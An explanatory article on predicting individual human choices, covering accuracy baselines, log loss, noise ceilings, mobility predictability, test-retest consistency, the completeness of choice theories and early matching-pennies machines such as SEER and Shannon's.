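# Predicting individual human choices: how accuracy depends on the predictor's inputs and the person's strategy

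## What it means to predict a person's choice

Predicting a person's choice means trying to work out which option they will take before they decide, or before anyone else learns what they decided. Psychologists and economists do this to test theories of how people decide, companies do it to sell things, and opponents in a game do it to win. The choice may be between two gambles, between liking and disliking a post, or between heads and tails. The accuracy of the prediction depends on what information the predictor has, and on whether the person minds being predicted and tries to prevent it.

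The *predictor* is the model or machine that outputs a guess about the choice or a probability for each option. The *subject* is the person who makes the choice. An *input* is any information the predictor receives, such as the subject's earlier choices, the options on offer, survey answers or a brain recording. Machine learning researchers usually call inputs "features" and call a predictor that sorts cases into a few classes a "classifier"; *Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2017) is a short introduction that uses these terms. The *baseline* is the accuracy a predictor can reach with no information about the subject, usually by guessing the most common choice every time.

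### One person or a group, one choice or many

If 80% of a shop's customers buy brand A, the forecast "80% will buy A" is exactly right about the group but doesn't identify which customers will buy B. Success with groups is therefore weak evidence of success with individuals. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 simulate how samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The simulated treatment effects (how far a message or other intervention shifts the average answer) correlated with the real ones at 0.85. But even these group-level effects were about twice as large as the real ones in the version *Nature* later published, as Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology points out.

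The figures for individuals are much lower. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, language models given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts averaged about 0.20. This correlation is across people and the earlier one is across experimental effects, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But a lower figure for individuals is to be expected, because averaging removes the individual variation that a predictor of individuals has to explain.

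*Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), a study with 522 people, separately scores how often the model matched each participant's own choice and how well the simulated data reproduced the group's patterns. Without separate scores, it is easy to overestimate how much a model has learned about individuals. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), language models predicted individual decisions with 68% precision after reading a conversation with each participant. Precision dropped only slightly when the researchers replaced the participant's side of the conversation with random text, so the models were mostly predicting what people generally do in that situation.

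When a person makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, the predictor can learn from their past choices. Someone deciding whether to emigrate has usually never faced that decision before, so the predictor has to rely on what other people did or on other facts about the person. Repetition also makes forecasts testable. One outcome can't show whether "80% likely" was right, but if a hundred such forecasts are accurate, about eighty should come true. Repetition may also help the person being predicted, who can learn how the predictor works if they see its guesses.

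Finally, a subject may be unaware of the predictor, or may know about it and gain by defeating it. The people in Peng and colleagues' studies answered surveys and had nothing to gain by making their twins' predictions wrong. A shopper who suspects that a website raises prices for likely buyers has a reason to hide an intention to buy. Accuracy measured on the first kind of subject can't be assumed to hold for the second without further evidence.

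### Accuracy, log loss and correlation

Suppose 100 people each choose between A and B, and 80 of them choose A. Guessing A for everyone is right 80% of the time. Now take a predictor that is right 85% of the time. The distance from the baseline to perfection is 20 points, and the predictor has covered 5 of them:

(85 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.25

If 80% of people choose option A over option B, a predictor that always guesses A is right 80% of the time. A predictor with 85% accuracy closes a quarter of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Perfect accuracy is too strict a target, since people don't always repeat their own answers, but the baseline correction matters whatever the target. The same 85% would be excellent if the population split evenly between A and B, and bad if 90% of people chose A.

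Researchers use different baselines. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compares its models with a constant probability equal to the overall frequency of the choice. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), which predicts people's answers to four-option questions, gives chance level as its example baseline, with each option at 25%. Chance is easier to beat whenever some options are more popular than others.

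Studies also define "accuracy" differently. Peng and colleagues use one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the human's, divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, which does not mean they were right three times in four. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same language model with no personal data scored 0.734.

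Accuracy measures only whether the final guess is correct, but many predictors output probabilities, which are usually scored by log loss. The loss for each choice is −ln q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to the option the subject actually picked. The score is the average loss over all choices, and lower is better. The loss is 0.22 if the predictor gave the actual choice a probability of 80%, 1.61 if it gave 20%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

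Here are five predictors facing the same 100 people.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss | Correlation of guesses with choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tosses a coin and reports 50% for each option | 50% on average | 0.69 | 0 on average |
| Baseline: reports 80% A for everyone | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reports 96% A for one half of the people and 64% A for the other half, correctly | 80% | 0.41 | 0 |
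| Guesses B for 15 people, 10 of them rightly, with well-judged probabilities | 85% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Makes the same guesses as the row above, but with 99% confidence each time | 85% | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The third predictor's probabilities are informative, since 18 of the 20 people who choose B are in the half it marked as less certain. Its accuracy still equals the baseline's, because A remains the better guess for everybody. The fifth predictor is as accurate as the fourth, but it assigns 99% probability to fifteen wrong guesses, which makes its log loss slightly worse than that of a coin toss.

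Log loss also has a property that makes it suitable for training. Suppose the subject picks A with probability p and the predictor reports q. The expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is zero only at q = p, where the expression is smallest, so the predictor does best by reporting the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such scores strictly proper and trace the logarithmic one to a 1952 proposal by Good. Some natural-looking scores reward false reports instead. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of absolute error, the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the true probability is 0.8, the expected error is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q, so the predictor does best by reporting 100% instead of 80%.

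The third measure, correlation, shows how closely the predictions rise and fall with the choices. For two-option choices, the common version is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for any strategy that ignores the input, such as "always guess A". A predictor can have a positive correlation even when it is less accurate than a constant guess. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026), language models were given descriptions of Serbian survey participants and predicted whether each person would like or dislike particular social media posts. Of the human reactions, 69.7% were likes, so always guessing "like" would be 69.7% accurate. An agent running on GPT-5.2 was 67.0% accurate, but its correlation was 0.29.

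When the agent guessed "dislike", it was correct 46.7% of the time. Only 30.3% of all reactions were dislikes, so these guesses were better than chance. But they still made the agent less accurate overall than a baseline that always guesses "like", because switching a guess to "dislike" raises accuracy only if the switch is right more than half the time. The agent is still the better choice for someone who wants to find people likely to object to a post, but not for someone who is paid per correct guess.

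On rating scales, two predictors can be equally accurate even if only one ranks people correctly. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. One predictor predicts 3 for both, and another predicts 3 and 5. Both are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

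The size of a correlation also depends on whether it is computed across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and correlate across people. An earlier study of digital twins, built from interviews, took one person at a time and correlated across questions, and it reported much higher figures. High correlations are easier to get across questions because some questions draw high answers from nearly everyone. A predictor that used only the average answer to each question could do well across questions while scoring zero across people.

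### What an extra input can and cannot do

More information about a subject can't make the best possible predictor worse, because the predictor can ignore any input that turns out to be useless. For any combination of inputs, this predictor guesses the option that is most probable given those inputs. Loog calls it the Bayes classifier, and *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) states that the theoretical error does not increase when inputs are added.

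A new input does not always reduce the error. If 70% of people in some situation choose A over B, the best guess is A, which is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose a new input splits these people into two equal groups, in which 80% and 60% choose A. The best guess is still A in both groups, so the error stays at 30%. If the shares are 95% and 45% instead, the best guess for the second group becomes B and the error drops to 25%. An input improves accuracy only where it changes the best guess, although log loss can improve in both cases.

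Real predictors must estimate these probabilities from limited data, and the estimates become less reliable as the number of inputs grows. Performance typically rises with the first few inputs, levels off and then declines. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) calls this peaking, or the Hughes phenomenon. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (Chen, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from 1,205 people who each made 64 choices between gambles. A random forest (a standard method that combines many decision trees) predicted 70.0% of held-out choices from the gambles alone, but only 61.8% when the researchers added a label identifying the person. The model with the label was 99% accurate on its training data, so it had mostly memorised that data. The label was still a useful input, because a neural network that used it to learn a compact numerical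 profile of each person reached 73.4%.

Models not trained on the task can fail in a similar way. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* covers 125 countries rather than individuals. The GPT and Gemini models predicted less accurately after receiving one more relevant input because they gave it too much weight.

The guarantee about the best possible predictor also depends on Loog's assumption that past and future cases come from the same distribution. This assumption matters most for a subject who resists prediction, who can break it by learning which inputs the predictor uses and changing behaviour in response. An input that was informative last week may then be useless or misleading.

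### Matching pennies

The simplest contest between a predictor and a subject is a game called matching pennies. Each side secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both reveal at once. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. With the predictor as the player who wants a match, the payoffs are:

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
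| **Subject plays heads** | Subject −1, predictor +1 | Subject +1, predictor −1 |
| **Subject plays tails** | Subject +1, predictor −1 | Subject −1, predictor +1 |

Whatever one side wins, the other loses, so if the predictor is right with probability a, the subject's average result per round is 1 − 2a pennies. At 50% accuracy the subject breaks even, at 55% the subject loses a tenth of a penny per round, and at 85% seven tenths. A subject who plays heads 80% of the time loses six tenths of a penny per round to a machine that always guesses heads. A subject can be sure of breaking even on average only by playing both sides equally often, with no pattern the predictor can find.

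People often fall into patterns such as win-stay/lose-switch, in which they repeat their last choice after a win and change it after a loss. In *The Anterior Insula Tracks Behavioral Entropy during an Interpersonal Competitive Game*, Takahashi, Izuma and colleagues (2015) measured how hard each player's next move was to predict from the preceding ones, in a game that the subject won by matching the opponent's choice. Players were less predictable when they believed their opponent was a person rather than a computer, although they faced the same program in both conditions. The effect was small and the analysis covered only 17 people, so this is weak evidence that predictability depends partly on whom people think they are playing against.

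The same game illustrates the main attitudes a subject may take towards a predictor. An *indifferent* subject doesn't care about the pennies and plays as they would without a predictor. A *randomising* subject flips the coin and plays whatever comes up, so no input reveals the choice in advance. A *masking* subject has already settled on heads and keeps a straight face, which hides the choice without changing it. A *misleading* subject plays heads in a run of low-stakes rounds until the predictor expects it, then plays tails when the stakes go up. A subject who *reacts to the prediction* learns the guess before moving and changes the choice because of it, which in this game means playing the other side.

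## How predictable people are at best, and how that limit is estimated

A predictor can be wrong because it lacks an input, because its model is weak, or because the choice varies in a way that no input explains. Suppose someone chooses either soup or salad at the same canteen every day, and half the days are cold. They choose soup on 80% of cold days and 20% of warm days. A predictor that isn't given the temperature can be right only half the time on average. A predictor that is given the temperature but was trained on only four lunches may do no better. A good model with the same input is right 80% of the time, and its remaining errors come from variation that the temperature doesn't explain.

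The *noise ceiling* is the best accuracy any predictor could reach from a given set of inputs. In this example it is 50% without the temperature and 80% with it. If the person always takes soup after skipping breakfast, knowing about breakfast could raise it further, because some lunches that looked random would become predictable. A claim such as "people are 80% predictable" therefore needs to name the inputs. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) note in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* that 55% accuracy is a striking success for predicting the direction of a stock price but a very poor result for predicting the movement of a planet. Mass, position and velocity nearly determine where a planet goes, while past prices are a small part of what moves a stock.

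Calculating an exact noise ceiling requires the true probability of each choice, which is unknown for real people. Researchers instead estimate the ceiling from the entropy of past behaviour, from how often people repeat their own answers, or from the accuracy of a very flexible model.

### From uncertainty to a maximum accuracy

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

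H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice that is certain has 0, and an 80/20 choice has 0.72. *Conditional entropy* is the average entropy that remains once the predictor has its inputs. In the canteen example, it is 1 bit without the temperature and 0.72 bits with it. Conditional entropy equals the log loss of the best possible predictor when both are measured in the same unit (0.72 bits is 0.50 nats).

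To turn this into a maximum accuracy for a two-way choice, suppose the best predictor is wrong a fraction e of the time. The remaining uncertainty is greatest if the risk of error is the same on every occasion, and it is then

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the error rate is 10%, the uncertainty can be at most 0.47 bits. If the measured uncertainty is 0.72 bits, the error rate must be at least 20%, so accuracy can't exceed 80%. This is a case of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.

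The ceiling can be lower than 80%. Suppose the choice is certain on 28% of days and a toss-up on the other 72%. The conditional entropy is again 0.72 bits, but the best predictor is right on all of the certain days and half of the others, which is 28% + 36% = 64% of days. This is the lowest possible ceiling for a two-way choice with this entropy, because the best predictor's error rate is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) credits this result to Hellman and Raviv, among others. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) gives both the upper and lower bounds on error for binary choices. Knowing only the entropy, we can therefore place the ceiling between 64% and 80%.

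With N options, the maximum accuracy Π is the solution of

H = h(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) derive this formula step by step in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. They keep the probability of the most likely option and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other N − 1 options. That can only raise the entropy, so the formula gives an upper limit on accuracy. The limit is loose if the other options are far from equally likely.

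*Equivalence between Time Series Predictability and Bayes Error Rate* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) measures this overestimate using an artificial series with three states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. In one version, the three possible next states have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, so no predictor can be right more than 40% of the time. The entropy is 1.52 bits, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 48%, roughly 8 percentage points too high. The paper also proves that the maximum accuracy for a series equals one minus the Bayes error rate, which is the error of the Bayes classifier described earlier. Researchers can therefore use existing methods for estimating that error, and on most of the simulated series these came much closer to the true maximum than the formula did.

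### How predictable phone users' movements are

The best-known upper limit on the accuracy of predicting human behaviour is 93%. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) estimated it from three months of billing records for 45,000 mobile phone users in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*. Each call revealed the nearest tower, which covered about 3 square kilometres on average, and the researchers used these records to build hourly sequences of locations. A typical user's location was unknown for about 70% of the hours, so they extrapolated to the limit that a complete record would give, after checking the method on 100 users with hourly records.

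They estimated entropy with a method from data compression. At each point in the sequence, the method finds the shortest stretch that hasn't appeared before. People with regular routines repeat long stretches, so the shortest new stretch is long and the estimated entropy is low. The typical result was 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.74 places. Users who moved at random among the towers they visited would have had about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 places.

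With 64 places, the formula links an accuracy of 93% to 0.78 bits. This ceiling is higher than the canteen's, even though the entropy is also slightly higher, because a wrong guess about location leaves 63 alternatives, compared with only one for lunch. Those 63 alternatives amount to about six bits of uncertainty per wrong guess, so the best predictor is rarely wrong about a person with 0.8 bits in total. The ceiling varied little between users, even between people who stayed near home and people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

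No predictor in the study was right 93% of the time. One simple rule, which guessed each user's most common location for that hour of the week, was right about 70% of the time overall and about 90% at night.

Most of the 93% may come from people staying where they are. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) used location data from the smartphones of 604 participants, most of them at a Danish university. With one-hour steps and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, close to the resolution of the phone study, they computed a ceiling of 95.5%. But guessing that the person would stay in the same square was right 88.3% of the time. They expect the ceiling to approach 100% as the time step shrinks or the squares grow, since almost everyone is in the same place one second later. When they predicted only where people would go next, ignoring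 how long they stayed, the ceiling fell to 71.1%. Guessing the place that most often followed the current one was right 39.8% of the time.

The ceiling also depends on how many places the formula counts. Nobody can reach all 64 of their usual places within an hour. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) reports that the ceiling drops to 81–85% if the formula counts only reachable places. Its own analysis predicted when people would visit places they had never been to before, with at most 41% accuracy.

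These objections all make 93% look too high, but other work has found computed ceilings that are too low. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2018) compares two kinds of model for predicting the next place a person visits, using three sets of location records. Markov chains use only the last few places, while recurrent neural networks can carry information from much earlier in the sequence.

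| Where the data came from | Computed ceiling | Best Markov chain | Best neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyon | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| Lake Geneva region | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Beijing | 43% | 40% | 70% |

No predictor can beat a true ceiling, so these ceilings were wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the error to the compression method, which misses links between distant parts of the sequence and so overestimates the entropy. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) finds the same bias in short records. An earlier sign of the problem appeared in Lu, Wetter and colleagues' *Approaching the Limit of Predictability in Human Mobility*, a study of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. The computed ceiling was 88%, but the study's Markov models were 95% accurate on one class of trajectories.

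So the formula tends to overestimate the ceiling, while the compression step tends to underestimate it. Without a good predictor to check against, we can't know which error is larger. The accuracy a predictor has reached on new data is firmer evidence, because the true ceiling must be at least that high.

### Asking the same person twice

*Test-retest consistency* is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. Many researchers treat it as a ceiling on prediction accuracy, reasoning that a model can't be expected to predict people's answers more accurately than they can reproduce them. Studies of digital twins, for example, often report accuracy as a share of this consistency.

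In *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, Anjali Sifar and Nisheeth Srivastava of IIT Kanpur measured how consistently people make risky choices. In their experiment, 58 people chose between a safe and a risky option in 60 problems over three weeks, and half of the problems came up a second time at least a week later. The share of people who took the risk in each problem was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two occasions. Individuals were much less consistent. Their median kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.32 means people repeated their choice 66% of the time.

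But the best possible predictor can beat 66%. Someone who picks A with a probability of 80% on each occasion, independently, gives the same answer twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, while a predictor that always guesses A is right 80% of the time. The second answer is a worse guide than the best guess because it contains noise of its own. In general, if a person repeats a fraction s of their choices and their underlying probabilities don't change, the ceiling for a predictor that knows those probabilities lies between

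s and ½(1 + √(2s − 1))

For s = 66%, the range is 66% to 78%. The lower end applies if some choices are certain and the rest are toss-ups, and the upper end applies if every choice is equally noisy. Retests can also mislead. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes them look more predictable than they are. People whose preferences really changed during the week look noisier than they were on either day.

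The same problem affects the paper's main conclusion. Models in prediction tournaments had reached correlations of 0.92 to 0.95 with group choice rates, and Sifar and Srivastava call this precision illusory because people's own group choice rates correlated at only 0.85 between the two occasions. But each problem came up twice for only about half of the 58 participants, so both sets of rates contain a lot of sampling noise. If the noise is similar on both occasions, a model that predicted the true rates exactly would have a correlation of √0.85 = 0.92 with either set. Sifar and Srivastava's earlier *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, which had the same design and number of participants, analysed the two halves of the repeated problems separately and found correlations of only 0.78 and 0.67, as one would expect from averages over half as many people. The group-level ceiling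 therefore depends partly on sample size, which makes the tournament results less paradoxical than they look but doesn't explain the low consistency of individuals.

The earlier paper also shows how an unmeasured input can look like noise. In a second experiment, 47 people learned about two options by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes, as many times as they liked, before making a final choice. Kappa was 0.40 for one half of the repeated problems and 0.32 for the other. Because the outcomes were random, a person could see quite different evidence the two times they faced a problem. In the problems where the difference between the two buttons' average outcomes was nearly the same both times, kappa rose to 0.73 and 0.78. These problems may also have been easier, since the evidence is most likely to be similar both times when outcomes vary little. Even so, much of the apparent inconsistency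 seems to have come from differences in what people had seen.

### Completeness and the lookup table

*Completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement over the baseline that a model captures:

(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

If the noise ceiling in the earlier example were 90%, the predictor with 85% accuracy would be 50% complete, because its 5-point gain over the 80% baseline is half of the 10 points that any model could gain.

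The lowest achievable error is hard to find, so Kleinberg and colleagues chose a task in which they could estimate it almost directly. They asked people recruited online to imitate a fair coin by writing strings of eight heads or tails. Participants had 30 seconds for each string and were paid only if a program couldn't confidently recognise their strings as human. After dropping participants who kept repeating the same string, the researchers had 21,975 strings from 471 people. The predictor is given the first seven flips and estimates the probability that the eighth is heads.

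There are only 128 possible sequences of seven flips, so the researchers could make a table of how often heads followed each one. With enough data, no predictor that sees only those seven flips can do better than this table. The researchers scored predictions by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so always answering 50% gives an error of 0.250.

| Predictor | Mean squared error |
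| --- | --- |
| Always answers 50% | 0.250 |
| Existing psychological theories | 0.249 |
| Lookup table | 0.243 |

The theories, which assume that people switch too often between heads and tails, were about 15% complete. People did switch too often, with 52.7% of flips differing from the one before, but their choices also depended on longer patterns. The next flip was heads 60% of the time after tails-heads-tails, compared with 44% after heads-tails-heads. Standard machine learning methods predicted almost as well as the table using features that psychologists had already proposed, so the theories seem to have used roughly the right features but combined them badly.

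Even the table predicts these people poorly. Its error of 0.243 corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 58%. The true ceiling is probably a little higher, because each entry in the table is estimated from only about 170 strings. This ceiling applies only to predictors that are given seven flips and not told whose they are. The table pools everyone's strings, so it can't account for a particular person's habits or earlier strings.

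The result extended beyond this one task. Kleinberg and colleagues used the original table to predict strings with other symbols and lengths, and the theories still captured at most about a fifth of the table's improvement. One theory was also about as complete when predicting baseball umpires' calls and rock-paper-scissors games on Facebook.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues also applied the measure to first moves in games and the value people place on lotteries, in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). The lottery data came from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the sure amount of money that each lottery was worth to them (*Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, 2019). The leading theory, cumulative prospect theory, holds that people misjudge probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. It was 95% complete for the average value the students gave each lottery,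 according to *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), and so far more complete than the theories of coin-flipping.

The theory is nearly complete only relative to its input, which describes the lottery and not the person. If one student values a lottery at 20 francs and another at 40, a model given only the lottery must predict the same value for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Information about the person may therefore improve predictions a lot.

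*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* raises a different doubt, that the theory may score well because it could fit almost any pattern of valuations. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) partly eases this doubt by showing that a version with only two adjustable parameters was almost as complete as the full theory, although it rules out many more patterns. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) scores a theory across its whole range of parameter values, so the theory loses points if many of those values fit badly.

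Lookup tables work only if the same situation occurs many times. For richer inputs, researchers use a strong learned model as the benchmark instead. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* uses TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data, and other researchers have fine-tuned language models to serve as benchmarks. Such a benchmark shows only the best accuracy achieved so far. If a better model appears later, every completeness score computed against the old one was too high.

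### When models stop improving

If increasingly flexible models all stop at the same accuracy, the remaining variation in people's choices may be chance. *Random Exploration is Random*, published in November 2026, makes a careful version of this argument with data from 1,392 people who played 169,376 short games.

In each game, called the Horizon Task, the player chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The first four plays are compulsory, which controls what the player has seen. The player then gets either one or six free choices. A player with only one choice has no reason to experiment, but a player with six may earn more by trying the machine that looks worse. People's first free choice is more variable in the longer games, and psychologists have explained this as deliberate randomness that helps people explore. The researchers asked whether neural networks could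 find a hidden pattern in this variability.

| What the model used | Accuracy with one free choice | Accuracy with six free choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current game, simple logistic model | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Current game, neural networks | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Current game and player's identity, neural networks | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Current and earlier games, neural networks | 78.4% | 73.0% |

The accuracies are for the first free choice, averaged over several network designs. Networks that weren't given the player's identity did no better than a three-parameter logistic model. Adding the identity narrowed the accuracy gap between short and long games from 8 points to 6. The gap was already there in each player's first game, so it didn't come from practice. Within the longer games, choices became more predictable as fewer plays remained, as we would expect if people vary their choices more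 when experimenting is worth more.

This is good evidence that weak models aren't the main reason for the gap, but much weaker evidence against missing inputs. The networks with access to earlier games received only the compulsory plays from them, not the player's free choices. They were also less accurate than the networks without any history. Since an extra input can't lower the ceiling on accuracy, they probably hadn't reached theirs, so their failure is little evidence about whether earlier games matter. The researchers list other inputs they didn't measure, such as gaze, fidgeting, attention and boredom. They conclude in the abstract that random exploration "truly is substantially random", but grant in the discussion that the remaining gap doesn't establish this.

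Failure to predict a person's choices can't establish that they are random. Suppose a subject playing matching pennies goes through the digits of pi, playing heads for odd digits and tails for even ones. Every network trained on the moves would stay at about 50% accuracy, and a compression method would give about 1 bit per move, but anyone who knew the rule and the starting point would be right every time. A single new input that reliably improves prediction, however, proves that some of the "noise" had a pattern. For a predictor that can't get the missing input, a hidden pattern limits accuracy just as real chance would.

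### Why a long record may not settle a new choice

All these ceilings assume that the future resembles the past. A person who has driven to work by the same road for ten years may do so because it is the fastest or out of habit. Both explanations fit every past trip equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what the driver will do when roadworks make the road slow.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out this problem mathematically for AI agents in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. The paper includes no tests on people. They assume that the agent pursues a known goal and has correct beliefs about what its actions do in familiar conditions. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results but can't see its internal model of how the world works.

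In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to get as many good outcomes as possible. Then its patients start taking a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. The researchers construct two internal models that the AI might have. According to their equations, the share of good outcomes that each model expects is:

| | Familiar conditions | After the second drug |
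| --- | --- | --- |
| First model, treatment A | 60% | 80% |
| First model, treatment B | 40% | 20% |
| Second model, treatment A | 60% | 40% |
| Second model, treatment B | 40% | 80% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything observable in familiar conditions, including how blood pressure relates to outcomes under each treatment. In those conditions, an AI with either model would choose A. Once the second drug arrives, an AI with the first model stays with A, while an AI with the second model switches to B. Only two fifths of patients had good blood pressure before then, and the record doesn't show how the others would respond to treatment if theirs were good, so the two models can make different predictions about them.

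More data from familiar conditions wouldn't help, because the models fit all of it equally well. The paper's first theorem gives the exact requirement for an observer to be able to rule out at least one decision in the new situation. This requirement is easier to meet if the new condition was common in the record, for example if most patients already had good blood pressure.

People don't satisfy the paper's assumptions, because their goals are partly unknown and their beliefs are often wrong. This should make the problem worse, since it gives an observer more possible explanations for their choices. An observer can therefore be highly accurate on a person's past choices and still be completely uncertain about a choice in new conditions, unless the observer also knows why the person made those past choices.

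### Whether physics sets a limit

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether physics would prevent even a machine that could measure anything measurable from predicting a person's choices. The machine would scan the person's brain without harming it, then give the probability of everything they might do next. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't prevent this, because the machine only has to get the probabilities right. Physicists can't say when a radioactive atom will decay, for example, but they can calculate the probability very precisely.

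Aaronson therefore looks for uncertainty without known probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. He starts from the no-cloning theorem, a result in quantum mechanics that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. He supposes that some quantum states have survived unrecorded from the early universe, so nobody could know what they are or have good grounds for giving them probabilities. He calls these states "freebits". If chaotic processes in the brain amplified them enough to affect whether a neuron fires, some human choices would be unpredictable even to the ideal machine.

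He offers this as a speculation that evidence could refute. It would be wrong if a scanner could copy everything relevant to a person's choices, such as the connections between neurons and their firing patterns, and smaller events added only ordinary noise.

Aaronson's proposal needs a microscopic state to influence a neuron, but it doesn't need the neuron to stay in a quantum state. It therefore isn't refuted by the common objection that the brain is too warm for quantum theories of the mind, which the physicist Max Tegmark supported in 2000 by calculating that quantum states of neurons would break down in far less than a trillionth of a second. A bigger problem is that nobody has shown that freebits exist or that they affect anyone's behaviour. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, also reject uncertainty without probabilities. On their view, the machine can assign probabilities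 to any unknown state, and log loss will measure how well it did.

Aaronson also considers the objection that advertisers already predict people quite well. He replies that predictors can be right often, or right about averages, even if nobody could foresee some choices. That seems correct, but it also means the argument has little bearing on the ceilings researchers have estimated so far. The networks in the Horizon Task, for example, had no data even on where the players were looking.

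## Predicting from a person's earlier moves

A person's earlier choices are among the easiest inputs to collect, and in matching pennies they may be all the predictor has. They don't help against a subject who flips the coin each time, but most people choose heads or tails themselves. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, two engineers at Bell Laboratories, built relay machines to look for patterns in those choices.

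### SEER and Shannon's machine

According to the abstract of his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, Hagelbarger wanted a computer that could adjust to changing conditions and thought telephone companies could use one because their customers' needs keep changing. SEER plays a coin-matching game in which it wins if the coins match, so it wins whenever it guesses the subject's choice correctly.

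Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, quote the machine's rules from that paper. Before each play, SEER's state depends on three facts:

1. whether it won or lost the play before last
2. whether its last choice was the same as the one before or different
3. whether it won or lost the last play

Each of the three facts has two possible values, so there are eight states. For each state, SEER keeps a counter that starts at zero. After a play in that state, the counter goes up by one if SEER would have won by repeating its previous choice, and down by one if it would have won by changing. The counter cannot go above +3 or below −3, which keeps old plays from outweighing recent ones. SEER treats a positive counter as an instruction to repeat and a negative one as an instruction to change.

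SEER also stores whether it won each of its last two plays in each state. It follows the counter if it won both, follows it with a probability of three quarters if it won one, and chooses at random if it lost both. Choosing at random limits the losses from a bad counter, since a random guess is right half the time whatever the subject does.

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays. Its states describe the last two plays from the subject's side: whether the subject won the first, then repeated or changed their choice, then won the second. These are the same eight states as SEER's with different labels, because SEER's choices and results determine the subject's choices. Unlike SEER, Shannon's machine stores only what the subject did the last two times each state came up. If the subject did the same thing both times, the machine predicts the same again. Otherwise it guesses at random,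 as Shannon explains in a 1953 memo that Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes.

The table shows Shannon's machine playing against an invented subject who always repeats a choice after winning and changes it after losing. The situation column gives the result of the play before last, whether the subject then repeated or changed the choice, and the result of the last play.

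| Play | Situation | Subject's record in this situation | Machine's guess | Subject's choice | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None yet | None | Tails (random) | Heads | Subject |
| 2 | None yet | None | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
| 3 | Won, same, lost | None | Heads (random) | Tails | Subject |
| 4 | Lost, different, won | None | Tails (random) | Tails | Machine |
| 5 | Won, same, lost | Changed once | Tails (random) | Heads | Subject |
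| 6 | Lost, different, won | Repeated once | Heads (random) | Heads | Machine |
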